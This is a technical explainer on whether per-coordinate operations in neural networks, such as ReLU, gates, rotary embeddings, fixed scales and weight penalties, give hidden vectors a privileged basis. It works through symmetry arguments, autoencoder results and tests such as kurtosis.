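# Per-coordinate operations beyond activation functions, and whether they give a neural network a privileged basis

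## Hidden vectors, coordinates and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The lists between the input and the output are called hidden vectors. In a large language model, the hidden vector for a single word has thousands of entries. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how trained networks compute their outputs, and they want to know what these entries stand for. Their work would be easier if each entry stood for one thing, such as French text or negation.

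Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on the operations around the vector. Matrix multiplication mixes all the entries. Activation functions, the gates of recurrent networks, dropout and many other operations act on each entry separately, so they may make individual entries special in a way that matrix multiplication cannot.

### Coordinates and changes of basis

The hidden vector h = (3, 1) has two entries, called its coordinates. They describe h relative to a basis, a set of directions whose weighted sums produce every vector in exactly one way. The network stores h in the basis of coordinate axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), since h = 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1).

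A rotation gives h new coordinates but keeps all lengths and angles. Turning h = (3, 1) by 45 degrees counterclockwise gives (1.41, 2.83), and the squares of the coordinates add up to 10 both before and after. A general invertible change of basis only needs an inverse, a matrix that undoes it. For example, the matrix T with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) sends (3, 1) to (7, 1), and its inverse T⁻¹, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1), sends (7, 1) back. T does not keep angles, since the two axes go from 90 degrees apart to 45.

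Now suppose that h sits between two dense linear layers, meaning layers that multiply by a full matrix of weights and do nothing else. One layer computes h = W₁x from the input x, and the next computes y = W₂h. Since T⁻¹T changes nothing, it fits between them at no cost:

y = W₂W₁x = (W₂T⁻¹)(TW₁)x

The brackets hold two new weight matrices. They define a network that gives the same output as the old one for every input, but its hidden vector is Th instead of h. For example, a second layer with weights (1, −1) maps the vector (3, 1) to 3 − 1 = 2. Its new weights are (1, −1)T⁻¹ = (0.5, −1.5), which map (7, 1) to 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 as well. Any invertible T works, and for a vector of 4,096 entries T contains almost 17 million numbers to choose. The coordinates therefore have no meaning of their own, and there is no fact about whether the first one is 3 or 7.

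*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about word embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each word or fragment of a word. Anyone who wants to interpret an embedding has to find the meaningful directions without relying on individual coordinates, for instance by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" to get a gender direction. A change of basis transforms that direction along with the embeddings, so it still represents gender even though its coordinates change.

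### Features and units

Gender here is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of hidden vectors. The hidden vector is then a weighted sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. This definition is loose. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, Olah points out that defining a feature as "a meaningful property" excludes features that people do not understand, while defining it as "any function of the input" includes arbitrary mixtures such as a detector for cars and cats. Olah leans towards defining features as the independent pieces into which a representation decomposes, but concedes that this is fuzzy.

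A unit is a component that researchers can identify and study on its own, such as a neuron, a memory cell or an expert. Units are part of the architecture, while features are learned in training, so the two don't necessarily match. Hinton and colleagues were already discussing concepts spread across many units in 1986 (Barez, Wu et al., *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Elhage and colleagues describe a vision neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

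### Two geometries behind a polysemantic coordinate

A coordinate may be polysemantic only because the features don't point along the axes, even when the network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

Suppose feature A has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature B has the direction (−0.71, 0.71). The two are orthogonal, and there are as many dimensions as features. Yet the second coordinate rises to 0.71 when either A or B is present, so it is polysemantic. Rotating by 45 degrees fixes this by putting each feature on its own axis.

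Three features can also lie in the same plane, 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). This is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. No rotation or other change of basis can make a coordinate respond to only one feature, because any coordinate in the plane is zero for at most one of the three directions.

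Superposition makes features interfere with one another. Projecting the hidden vector onto a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature. When only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The −0.5 is interference, and replacing negative readings with zero removes it. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so C is still correctly read as absent, but A and B come out at half their true strength. Superposition is therefore most useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent, because two of them are then seldom present together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training finds such solutions. They gave a small network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were usually present, the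 network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition by feature directions rather than neurons, and require that some decoder can recover the features. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, likewise distinguish features that overlap from features that are merely off the axes. They then use "more monosemantic" as shorthand for "less superposition", which leaves open whether any feature lies on an axis.

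Superposition also motivated the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a much longer vector with only a few nonzero entries. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a layer of 512 neurons, using vectors of up to 131,072 entries and hoping that each entry would represent one feature.

A polysemantic neuron can sometimes give a lower loss than a monosemantic one, even when features never occur together. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two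 words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

It is less clear how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from each cause. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, but its author had no demonstration of them in a real model and thought superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of polysemanticity.

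### Privileged bases

The term "privileged basis" entered this literature through work on the transformer, the architecture of most large language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which starts as the initial embedding.

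Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, observed that layers use the residual stream only through matrices. One could rotate the stream, rotate all those matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour as it was. Many transformers also divide the stream by the root mean square of its entries before each layer, a step known as RMSNorm. That does no harm to the argument for rotations, which preserve length, and *ARO* (2026), a paper on methods for training large models, spells out the resulting symmetry across all layers. It does rule out most matrices like T, which change lengths. (In practice a few residual-stream coordinates take on outsized values, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally blame on the optimizer.)

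In the 2021 paper, a vector has a privileged basis when something in the architecture encourages features to align with its coordinates. Elhage and colleagues held that only three kinds of vector in a transformer have one: tokens, attention patterns, and the activations inside MLP layers. They wrote that it makes little sense to speak of "neurons" in the residual stream.

This definition combines a fact about architecture with an expectation about training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, an activation function makes the axes special, but features may or may not align with them. The paper treats a privileged basis as only the minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. It is safer to define the two ideas separately. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions. Basis alignment is the measured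 tendency of learned features or activations to lie along the coordinate axes.

The familiar case is ReLU, the activation function that replaces every negative coordinate with zero. Let R be the rotation by 45 degrees and apply both operations to (1, −1), in either order:

ReLU(R(1, −1)) = ReLU(1.41, 0) = (1.41, 0)

R(ReLU(1, −1)) = R(1, 0) = (0.71, 0.71)

The results differ, so ReLU does not commute with the rotation, and we cannot move R past ReLU to cancel it with its inverse. No other matrix applied after ReLU could reproduce the effect of rotating first. ReLU sends both (1, −1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0), but rotating first and then applying ReLU sends them to (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The matrix would therefore have to send (1, 0) to two different vectors. Swapping the two coordinates does commute with ReLU, so the numbering of neurons carries no information.

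An activation function can be nonlinear without singling out any axes. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, constructs nonlinear functions that change a vector's length but not its direction, and that satisfy f(Rx) = Rf(x) for every rotation R. ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately.

To explain why features might follow the axes that an operation singles out, Olah compares activation functions to a processor whose instructions act on whole bytes. A program for such a machine will tend to keep each variable in its own bytes, because scattering the bits would make every operation awkward. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides some experimental support. It used specially built activation functions to privilege a set of directions other than the coordinate axes, and the trained networks'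 activations clustered around those directions alone. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the clustering, but it doesn't show that the clustered activations are interpretable.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B that would reproduce the language model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about 100 times fewer MLP activations than MLP outputs, even though the outputs are just the activations multiplied by one more matrix. With a better method for scoring each coordinate's contribution, about 200 neurons were nearly enough. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations' privileged basis explains the difference. This is plausible, but the activation and output vectors also differ in width, and a small set of useful neurons can still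 consist of polysemantic ones. The LessWrong post cites a count for GPT-2, in which only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons had a short explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity, although every neuron has its own activation function.

### Other operations that act on single coordinates

ReLU multiplies each coordinate by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it is not. Many other parts of a network also multiply each coordinate by a number, hᵢ → dᵢhᵢ, but differ in where the multiplier dᵢ comes from.

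| Operation | Where it occurs | The multiplier dᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scale | Normalisation layers | A trained number, the same for every input |
| Gate | LSTMs and other recurrent networks | A number computed from the input, usually between 0 and 1 |
| Diagonal state matrix | Mamba and related sequence models | A factor that carries one memory entry from each step to the next |
| Dropout mask | Training only, as a rule | Zero at random, otherwise a constant |
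| Top-k selection | Some sparse layers and autoencoders | 1 for the k largest entries, 0 for the rest |
| Expert routing | Mixture-of-experts layers | One weight for a whole block of units, zero if the router passes the block over |

Training adds other coordinate-wise operations that do not directly change the hidden vector. The optimizer Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, and an L1 penalty on activations increases the loss in proportion to the absolute value of each one. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists normalisers, initialisers, regularisers and optimisers, along with activation functions, as possible sources of distinguished directions.

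Per-coordinate operations all act on each coordinate separately, but their effects differ. A fixed scale between two matrices can be folded into either matrix, while a gate that changes with every input cannot. Even when an operation singles out the axes, training determines whether any features align with them. Which of these operations make a network's coordinates worth interpreting?

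## When a per-coordinate operation can be absorbed into the weights

When two dense linear layers have nothing between them, multiplying the first layer's output by any invertible matrix T can be undone by absorbing T's inverse into the second layer's weights, so the hidden vector between them has no preferred axes. Adding a per-coordinate operation between the layers changes this only if the weights on either side cannot compensate for T.

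### Folding a fixed scale

Suppose a fixed scale sits between the layers, so that y = W₂DW₁x, where D is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each coordinate by its own number. Let W₁ have rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), let D multiply the two coordinates by 2 and 0.5, and let W₂ have rows (1, 4) and (−2, 2). For the input (1, 1), the first layer gives (3, 2), the scale turns this into (6, 1), and the second layer gives (10, −10).

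We can remove D by multiplying it into either layer. Multiplying it into the first gives DW₁, with rows (2, 4) and (1.5, −0.5), which maps (1, 1) directly to (6, 1). Multiplying it into the second gives W₂D, with rows (2, 2) and (−4, 1), which maps (3, 2) directly to (10, −10). Either way, the network's output stays the same for every input.

An operation is foldable if one can multiply it into neighbouring weights in this way without changing what the network computes. For any network with a foldable scale, some network without that scale computes the same function, so the scale alone gives no reason to interpret the coordinates individually.

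Whether a scale can be absorbed into the weights depends on how the scaled vector is used. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, work out the conditions for methods that adapt a trained model by adding a few new parameters. If several layers take the scaled vector as input, each must absorb the scale. If the vector also runs along a skip connection, which adds it unchanged to a later vector, that path has no weights to absorb the scale. If the operation adds a number as well as multiplying, the next layer needs a bias to absorb the shift.

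One example is (IA)³, which learns a scale for each hidden neuron of an MLP layer. The scale comes after the activation function, so the layer's output weights can always absorb it. The input weights, which come before the activation function, can absorb any nonnegative scale if the function is ReLU, but only 0 or 1 if it is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

### The remaining symmetry

The same question applies to any matrix, not just a scale. Let φ be the operation between the layers, so that y = W₂φ(W₁x), and replace W₁ by TW₁. The vector that enters φ is now Th instead of h. To restore the output, we need one invertible matrix B such that

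φ(Th) = Bφ(h) for every h.

Replacing W₂ by W₂B⁻¹ then cancels the change exactly. The remaining symmetry of φ is the set of all invertible T for which such a B exists, and φ is symmetry-breaking if some invertible T is not in this set. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls this set the intertwiner group. It shows that one can apply a matrix from this group at every layer of a plain feedforward network at once without changing the function the network computes. Skip connections add restrictions, because vectors that the network adds together must undergo the same change of basis.

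It is tempting to require B = T, so that the network applies T, then the operation, then T⁻¹. But this is too strict. Take the matrix T from before, with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the scale D from above. T sends (3, 2) to (8, 2), D turns that into (16, 1), and T⁻¹ gives (7.5, 1), although the original network had (6, 1). The right choice is B = DTD⁻¹, with rows (2, 4) and (0, 1). Its inverse has rows (0.5, −2) and (0, 1), and sends (16, 1) to (6, 1) as required. Nothing prevents the second layer from using this matrix, so a fixed scale with no zero entries leaves every invertible T available. (A recurrent layer is different. Its output is also its next input, so the same T has to appear on both sides, and then even a fixed diagonal matrix matters.)

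Adding a bias also acts on each coordinate separately, and it doesn't break the symmetry either. Since T(h + b) = Th + Tb, we can apply T to the hidden vector h if we also replace the bias b with Tb. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the bias (1, 0), which affects one coordinate, into (0.71, 0.71), which affects both and is an equally valid bias. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) accordingly lists every invertible matrix as a symmetry of two linear layers with biases.

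### Elementwise nonlinearities

Now let φ apply a curved function σ, such as GELU, to each coordinate. For a vector with two coordinates, the first entry of the condition reads

σ(T₁₁h₁ + T₁₂h₂) = B₁₁σ(h₁) + B₁₂σ(h₂).

The right-hand side is a function of h₁ plus a function of h₂, so differentiating it with respect to h₁ and then h₂ gives zero. The same derivative of the left-hand side is T₁₁T₁₂σ″(T₁₁h₁ + T₁₂h₂), which must therefore be zero for all h₁ and h₂. Because σ is curved, σ″ is nonzero somewhere, so T₁₁ or T₁₂ must be zero.

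The same argument applies to every row of T and, in longer vectors, to every pair of coordinates. Since T is invertible, each row and each column therefore has exactly one nonzero entry. Mathematicians call such a matrix monomial. It reorders and rescales the coordinates without mixing them, as does the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (−2, 0).

ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so it needs a different argument. If T₁₁ and T₁₂ are both nonzero, the left-hand side has a crease along the slanted line T₁₁h₁ + T₁₂h₂ = 0. The right-hand side can have creases only where h₁ = 0 or h₂ = 0, so the two sides cannot be equal.

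The allowed scales depend on the function. ReLU allows every positive scale, because ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for every positive c. Near zero, GELU(t) is roughly t/2 + 0.4t². Replacing t by ct multiplies the first term by c and the second by c², so GELU allows only c = 1, where the two factors are equal. Tanh allows both c = 1 and c = −1, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t).

Li and colleagues state this result as Lemma VI.2, under the heading that the activation fixes the privileged basis. They call it classical and credit Sussmann (1992) and Chen and colleagues (1993), who found the symmetries of tanh networks, as well as Godfrey and colleagues. Their lemma covers only the strict case B = T. The wider test also allows a few rescalings, but no mixing of coordinates. For example, if σ squares its input, doubling a coordinate before σ has the same effect as quadrupling it afterwards. *Scale Equivariant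 Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates the general theorem of Godfrey and colleagues that T is monomial for every nonlinear σ that is differentiable except at finitely many points. Adjustable biases can add a little more freedom. For example, the sigmoid satisfies σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), so one can flip the sign of a sigmoid neuron if the next layer's bias absorbs the constant 1.

For ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse. If every allowed matrix maps a finite set of half-lines from the origin onto itself, those half-lines must all lie along the coordinate axes. The symmetry of the operation is therefore enough to recover the axes, so calling the basis "privileged" describes more than how the network stores its numbers.

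They compared allowed and forbidden matrices in a small convolutional network that classified photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with about 87% accuracy. They multiplied the weights before one ReLU layer by either a random allowed matrix or a random orthogonal one (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). Then they froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs, or passes through the data. Accuracy fell much less with the allowed matrices, as expected from the algebra, because the next layer can undo an allowed matrix exactly, but no choice of its weights can undo a typical rotation for all inputs.

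In another experiment, they joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another, which had started from different random weights. When they connected the two with a monomial matrix, the loss of accuracy stayed below about 10% at most layers. The loss was smaller with an unrestricted matrix. So relabelling and rescaling neurons accounts for much but not all of the difference between two training runs.

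### Gates

A gate's multipliers change with the input x. Write D(x) for the diagonal matrix that holds them, with entries d₁(x), d₂(x) and so on. The condition is now D(x)T = BD(x), with the same B for every input x. Its entry in row i and column j is

dᵢ(x)Tᵢⱼ = Bᵢⱼdⱼ(x).

If Tᵢⱼ is nonzero, dᵢ(x) must be a constant multiple of dⱼ(x). A fixed scale always meets this requirement because its entries are constant. If the ratio between every two entries of the gate varies with the input, T must be diagonal. Permutations are also allowed if we reorder the weights that compute the gate, so the full set of allowed matrices is the set of all monomial matrices.

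When T mixes coordinates, the correction it needs depends on the gate's multipliers, so a fixed W₂ can't correct for T on every input. In the earlier example, with the multipliers (2, 0.5) and h = (3, 2), the second layer could correct for T by using the matrix with rows (0.5, −2) and (0, 1). Suppose another input gives the same h but the multipliers (0.5, 2). The original network then has (1.5, 4) after the gate. The changed network has (4, 4), which the same correction turns into (−6, 4). A correction with rows (0.5, −0.125) and (0, 1) would give (1.5, 4), but it would fail on the first input.

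The ratios between the gate's entries must vary with the input; it isn't enough for the entries to differ. A gate with entries 2g(x) and g(x) has two different entries whenever g(x) is nonzero, but it is the number g(x) times a fixed scale, so every invertible T remains available. Under the strict test B = T, different entries would be enough, because a matrix that commutes with a diagonal matrix with distinct diagonal entries is itself diagonal. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) proves this as a short lemma.

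Many recent language models have gates in their MLP layers. In the SwiGLU design, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one from a linear map and one from a linear map followed by the activation function SiLU. One can rescale the purely linear factor by any nonzero number and compensate in the next layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the remaining symmetry of the hidden neurons is the full monomial group, which consists of permutations combined with nonzero rescalings, including negative ones. The neurons are therefore well defined, but the sign of their activations is arbitrary, so someone interpreting a SwiGLU neuron has no reason to expect the positive activations to be the meaningful ones.

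### Rotation blocks

Some operations act on pairs of coordinates. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) is a common way to give a language model's attention layers each token's position in the text. These layers compute query and key vectors, whose inner products determine how much one token attends to another. RoPE rotates successive pairs of coordinates in these vectors by angles proportional to the token's position.

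A rotation by a fixed angle is a fixed matrix, so it can be absorbed into the weights. If the angle varies and is sometimes zero, the condition at angle zero forces B = T, so T must commute with all the rotations. Suppose T doubles the first coordinate of a pair and leaves the second alone. B would then have to double the first coordinate at angle zero and the second at 90 degrees, and no single B does both. Li and colleagues calculate that, for a general diagonal T, the two entries of a pair must be equal, except at angles that are multiples of 180 degrees, where the rotation at most changes signs.

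Rotations of the same plane commute, so within each pair, T can be any rotation combined with a uniform scale. It cannot mix pairs that turn at different rates. RoPE thus privileges the planes but not the axes inside them, and the smallest unit one could hope to interpret is a pair of coordinates. Without RoPE, the planes are no longer privileged either. Zhao and colleagues note that attention then allows any invertible change of basis for the queries, provided the keys undergo the matching change.

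The table collects the cases. It assumes free weight matrices on both sides of the operation.

| Operation | Remaining symmetry | What the operation singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale without zeros, or a bias | Every invertible matrix | Nothing |
| Division by the vector's length | Orthogonal matrices, with a uniform scale | No direction |
| Rotation of pairs by varying angles | Rotation and uniform scaling within each pair | Planes |
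| Gate whose entries vary in ratio | Permutations with any nonzero scales | Axes |
| ReLU | Permutations with positive scales | Axes and their signs |
| tanh | Permutations with sign flips | Axes and their scales |
| GELU or SiLU | Permutations | Axes, signs and scales |

These are the symmetries that an operation allows for all values of the surrounding weights. A particular network can have more. Suppose a neuron's output enters the next layer with weight 4. We could replace the neuron with two copies of it, with outgoing weights 1 and 3, or 10 and −6, and the network would still compute the same function. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove that in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of symmetries affects the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features,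 or by undoing one of these steps.

None of these steps rotates the existing neurons, but they can still make comparisons of whole activation vectors misleading. Theiss and colleagues construct networks that compute exactly the same function but differ almost completely in which inputs have similar activation vectors. It is unclear whether the known symmetries are the only ones. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) describes the existence and number of parameter space symmetries as open questions.

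### Symmetry that only the training objective breaks

Two networks that compute the same function can still differ in their training loss, because the loss often includes a penalty on the weights themselves. The penalty can then favour some bases over others even though the function is indifferent to them. (An optimizer such as Adam can favour some bases without any penalty.)

The linear autoencoder is the simplest case and has been completely solved. Its encoder W₁ compresses each data vector x to k hidden coordinates, and its decoder W₂ maps them back to an approximation of x. Training minimises the squared difference between x and W₂W₁x. The best solution keeps the part of x that lies along the top k principal directions, which are the orthogonal directions in which the data vary most. No operation separates the two matrices, so without a penalty every invertible change of the hidden basis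 leaves the loss unchanged. The autoencoder therefore finds the space that the principal directions span, but its hidden coordinates can be any invertible mixture of them.

The most common penalty is L2, also known as weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. If a single hidden coordinate has an encoder weight and a decoder weight whose product is 1, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but their squares add up to 2 and 100.01. The penalty therefore rules out most rescalings, but not rotations, which preserve sums of squares. Kunin and colleagues prove that a uniform L2 penalty on both matrices reduces the symmetry from all invertible matrices to the orthogonal ones. If the penalty applies only to the product W₂W₁, all invertible matrices remain symmetries because they leave the product unchanged.

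Kunin and colleagues wrote their paper after a puzzling earlier result. Another paper had reported reading the principal directions off a trained autoencoder, which the symmetry should have made impossible. Kunin and colleagues found that its code used L2 regularisation. With that penalty, the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, recovers the principal directions from the decoder's weights. The hidden coordinates can still be any rotation of those directions, so looking at the coordinates one at a time would not reveal them.

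A ReLU network starts with less freedom, and the same penalty leaves less of it. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights have length 4 and its outgoing weights have length 1, so the squares add up to 17. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones makes both lengths 2, and the squares then add up to only 8. The penalty therefore fixes each neuron's scale, leaving only permutations from the symmetries in the table. Theiss and colleagues establish conditions under which choosing the smallest-norm solution also removes the ambiguity from duplicated and cancelling neurons, so that each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function.

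A penalty aligns the coordinates of the linear autoencoder with the principal directions only if it treats the coordinates differently. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) gives each hidden coordinate its own penalty λᵢ, with λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λₖ. The loss is then lowest when the direction with the greatest variance is on the coordinate with the smallest penalty.

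For example, two principal directions might have variances σᵢ² of 4 and 2, with penalty coefficients λᵢ of 0.4 and 1 on the corresponding hidden coordinates. At the optimum, the squared length of the weights for coordinate i is 1 − λᵢ/σᵢ², which gives 0.9 and 0.5. The total penalty over the encoder and decoder is 2 × (0.4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5) = 1.72. Rotating the hidden coordinates, and the weights with them, raises the penalty to 1.96 at 45 degrees and 2.20 at 90 degrees, but doesn't change the reconstruction error.

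Bao and colleagues prove that in general the only symmetries left at the optimum are reflections, which flip the signs of individual coordinates. They also prove that there are no other local minima in which training could get stuck. Both results assume that every λᵢ is smaller than the variance of the k-th principal direction, because a larger penalty would shrink some coordinate to zero.

The data must also have a different variance along each principal direction. If two directions have the same variance, the data look the same when that pair is rotated, and *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) points out that principal component analysis then returns an arbitrary rotation within their plane. Even when the directions are unique, they are only the directions of greatest variance and may not mean anything to a person.

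### Weak and strong symmetry breaking

The unequal penalties break the rotational symmetry, so gradient descent should eventually find the axes, but Bao and colleagues found that this can take very long. In the example with two coordinates, the penalties for the best and the worst rotation differ by 2 × (1 − 0.4) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.48, which is twice the gap between the two λ's times the gap between the two squared lengths. With more coordinates, all the λ's still have to fit between zero and the smallest of the k variances, so the gaps shrink. Their product shrinks even faster, so the loss becomes almost flat along the direction of rotation.

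Flatness alone would not matter if gradient descent could take larger steps. But the same loss is steep in other directions, and the steepest one limits the step size. The condition number, which is the largest curvature at the minimum divided by the smallest, measures the problem. Bao and colleagues estimate it from two directions. Rescaling the first component gives a large curvature, and rotating two neighbouring coordinates gives a small one. For the two-coordinate example, their formulas give 7.2 and 0.17, a ratio of 42. For k coordinates, they show that the condition number is at least

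2(k − 1)(σ₁² − σₖ²) · [(σ₂² − σₖ²) + … + (σₖ₋₁² − σₖ²)] / (σ₁²σₖ²).

If the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k, the bound simplifies to (k − 1)³(k − 2)/k, which is about 580 for 10 coordinates and about 950,000 for 100. It is also optimistic because it assumes the best possible λ's, and choosing those requires knowing the variances in advance.

The experiments support this analysis. Bao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 20 hidden coordinates on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The coordinates never aligned with the principal directions under a uniform penalty. With unequal penalties, they aligned slowly under gradient descent with momentum and faster under Adam. On synthetic data with 1,000 input dimensions, autoencoders with unequal penalties and a large hidden vector failed to reach even a loose standard of alignment within 50,000 epochs when trained with Adam. Those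 trained with a version of nested dropout, which removes later coordinates more often than earlier ones, also failed.

The reconstruction error showed almost none of this. It fell quickly because the right space is easy to find, and rotating the coordinates within that space doesn't change the error. A training curve that has levelled off is therefore poor evidence that the coordinates have settled.

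Bao and colleagues call this weak symmetry breaking and propose a stronger alternative, the rotation augmented gradient, which adds a small rotation of the hidden coordinates to every update. The rotation is computed from the correlations between the coordinates and leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Autoencoders trained with this method aligned much faster, and it worked far better with large hidden vectors. The slow alignment was therefore due to the penalties favouring the axes only weakly, not to a general inability of gradient-based training to find them.

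## How to tell whether coordinates are privileged, aligned with features, or interpretable

An operation's remaining symmetry shows whether the operation singles out the coordinate axes, but not whether training aligns features with those axes or whether a person can interpret any one coordinate. People use the word "privileged" for all three claims, but each needs its own evidence.

### Three separate claims

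A ReLU layer with two neurons can represent three features, exactly one of which is present at a time, by storing A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (1, 1). The next layer can distinguish them without error because h₁ − h₂ is positive only for A, h₂ − h₁ only for B, and h₁ + h₂ − 1 only for C. C lies halfway between the two axes, even though ReLU singles those axes out.

Even perfect alignment does not make the units interpretable. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) imagine a layer of 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Every neuron is polysemantic, even though every feature lies exactly on an axis. The model can distinguish a neuron's two features if it also represents the kind of text in the input.

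Godfrey and colleagues tested whether a trained network depends on its axes by rotating a single layer and retraining the later ones. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the layers of an image classifier one after another, each time freezing the network up to that layer and retraining the rest. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as it would have if the frozen layers had never been trained.

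The axes therefore mattered, but a neuron that is important in one network need not have a counterpart in another. Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two networks trained from different random weights, choosing the pairing that made their activations most similar. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely improved the match. At every width except the narrowest, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

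### Kurtosis across coordinates

Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. To compute it, one subtracts the mean from each number, then divides the average fourth power of the results by the square of their average square. Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis of the coordinates of each token's vector in the transformer residual stream, then averaged it over many tokens.

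If features point in random directions, the kurtosis across coordinates should be 3. One can draw a random direction in a high-dimensional space by drawing each coordinate independently from a Gaussian and rescaling the vector, so each feature adds a scaled set of Gaussian draws to the coordinates. The sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. Sparse features aligned with the axes put large values in a few coordinates, which raises the kurtosis.

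For example, the vector (4, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a mean of 0. Its squares average 4 and its fourth powers average 64, so its kurtosis is 64/4² = 4. Now rotate by 45 degrees in the plane of coordinates 1 and 3, and again in the plane of coordinates 2 and 4. The result is (2.83, −2.83, 2.83, −2.83, 0, 0, 0, 0). The squares still average 4, but the fourth powers average only 32, so the kurtosis falls to 2. (The benchmark of 3 is for long vectors. Over all rotations, a vector with n entries averages 3(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 2.33 for 8 entries and 2.999 for 4,096.)

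A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the basis is unprivileged. Elhage and colleagues point out that features with Gaussian strengths would give 3 even if each had its own axis. Sparse features can also give 3. Suppose one sixth of the entries are 1, one sixth are −1, and the rest are 0. The squares and the fourth powers both average 1/3, so the kurtosis is (1/3)/(1/9) = 3, although every active feature lies on an axis.

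A high kurtosis is more informative, especially if a random rotation brings it back to 3, as it did in the residual stream. But high kurtosis shows only that some coordinates are unusual. A few coordinates that are large for every token would produce it, whatever they represent.

### Sweeping a spotlight between the axes

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* checks whether activations cluster around particular directions. It takes two directions that an operation singles out and rotates a vector, the "spotlight", through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle, it measures the fraction of activation vectors whose cosine similarity with the spotlight is at least some threshold, such as 0.9 (within about 26 degrees). It then repeats the sweep for other pairs of directions.

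In two dimensions, the vector (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 with the first axis and 0.89 with the diagonal. With a cosine threshold between these values, a spotlight pointed along the axis counts the vector, but one pointed at 45 degrees does not. If many vectors lie near the axes, the count peaks every 90 degrees as the spotlight rotates.

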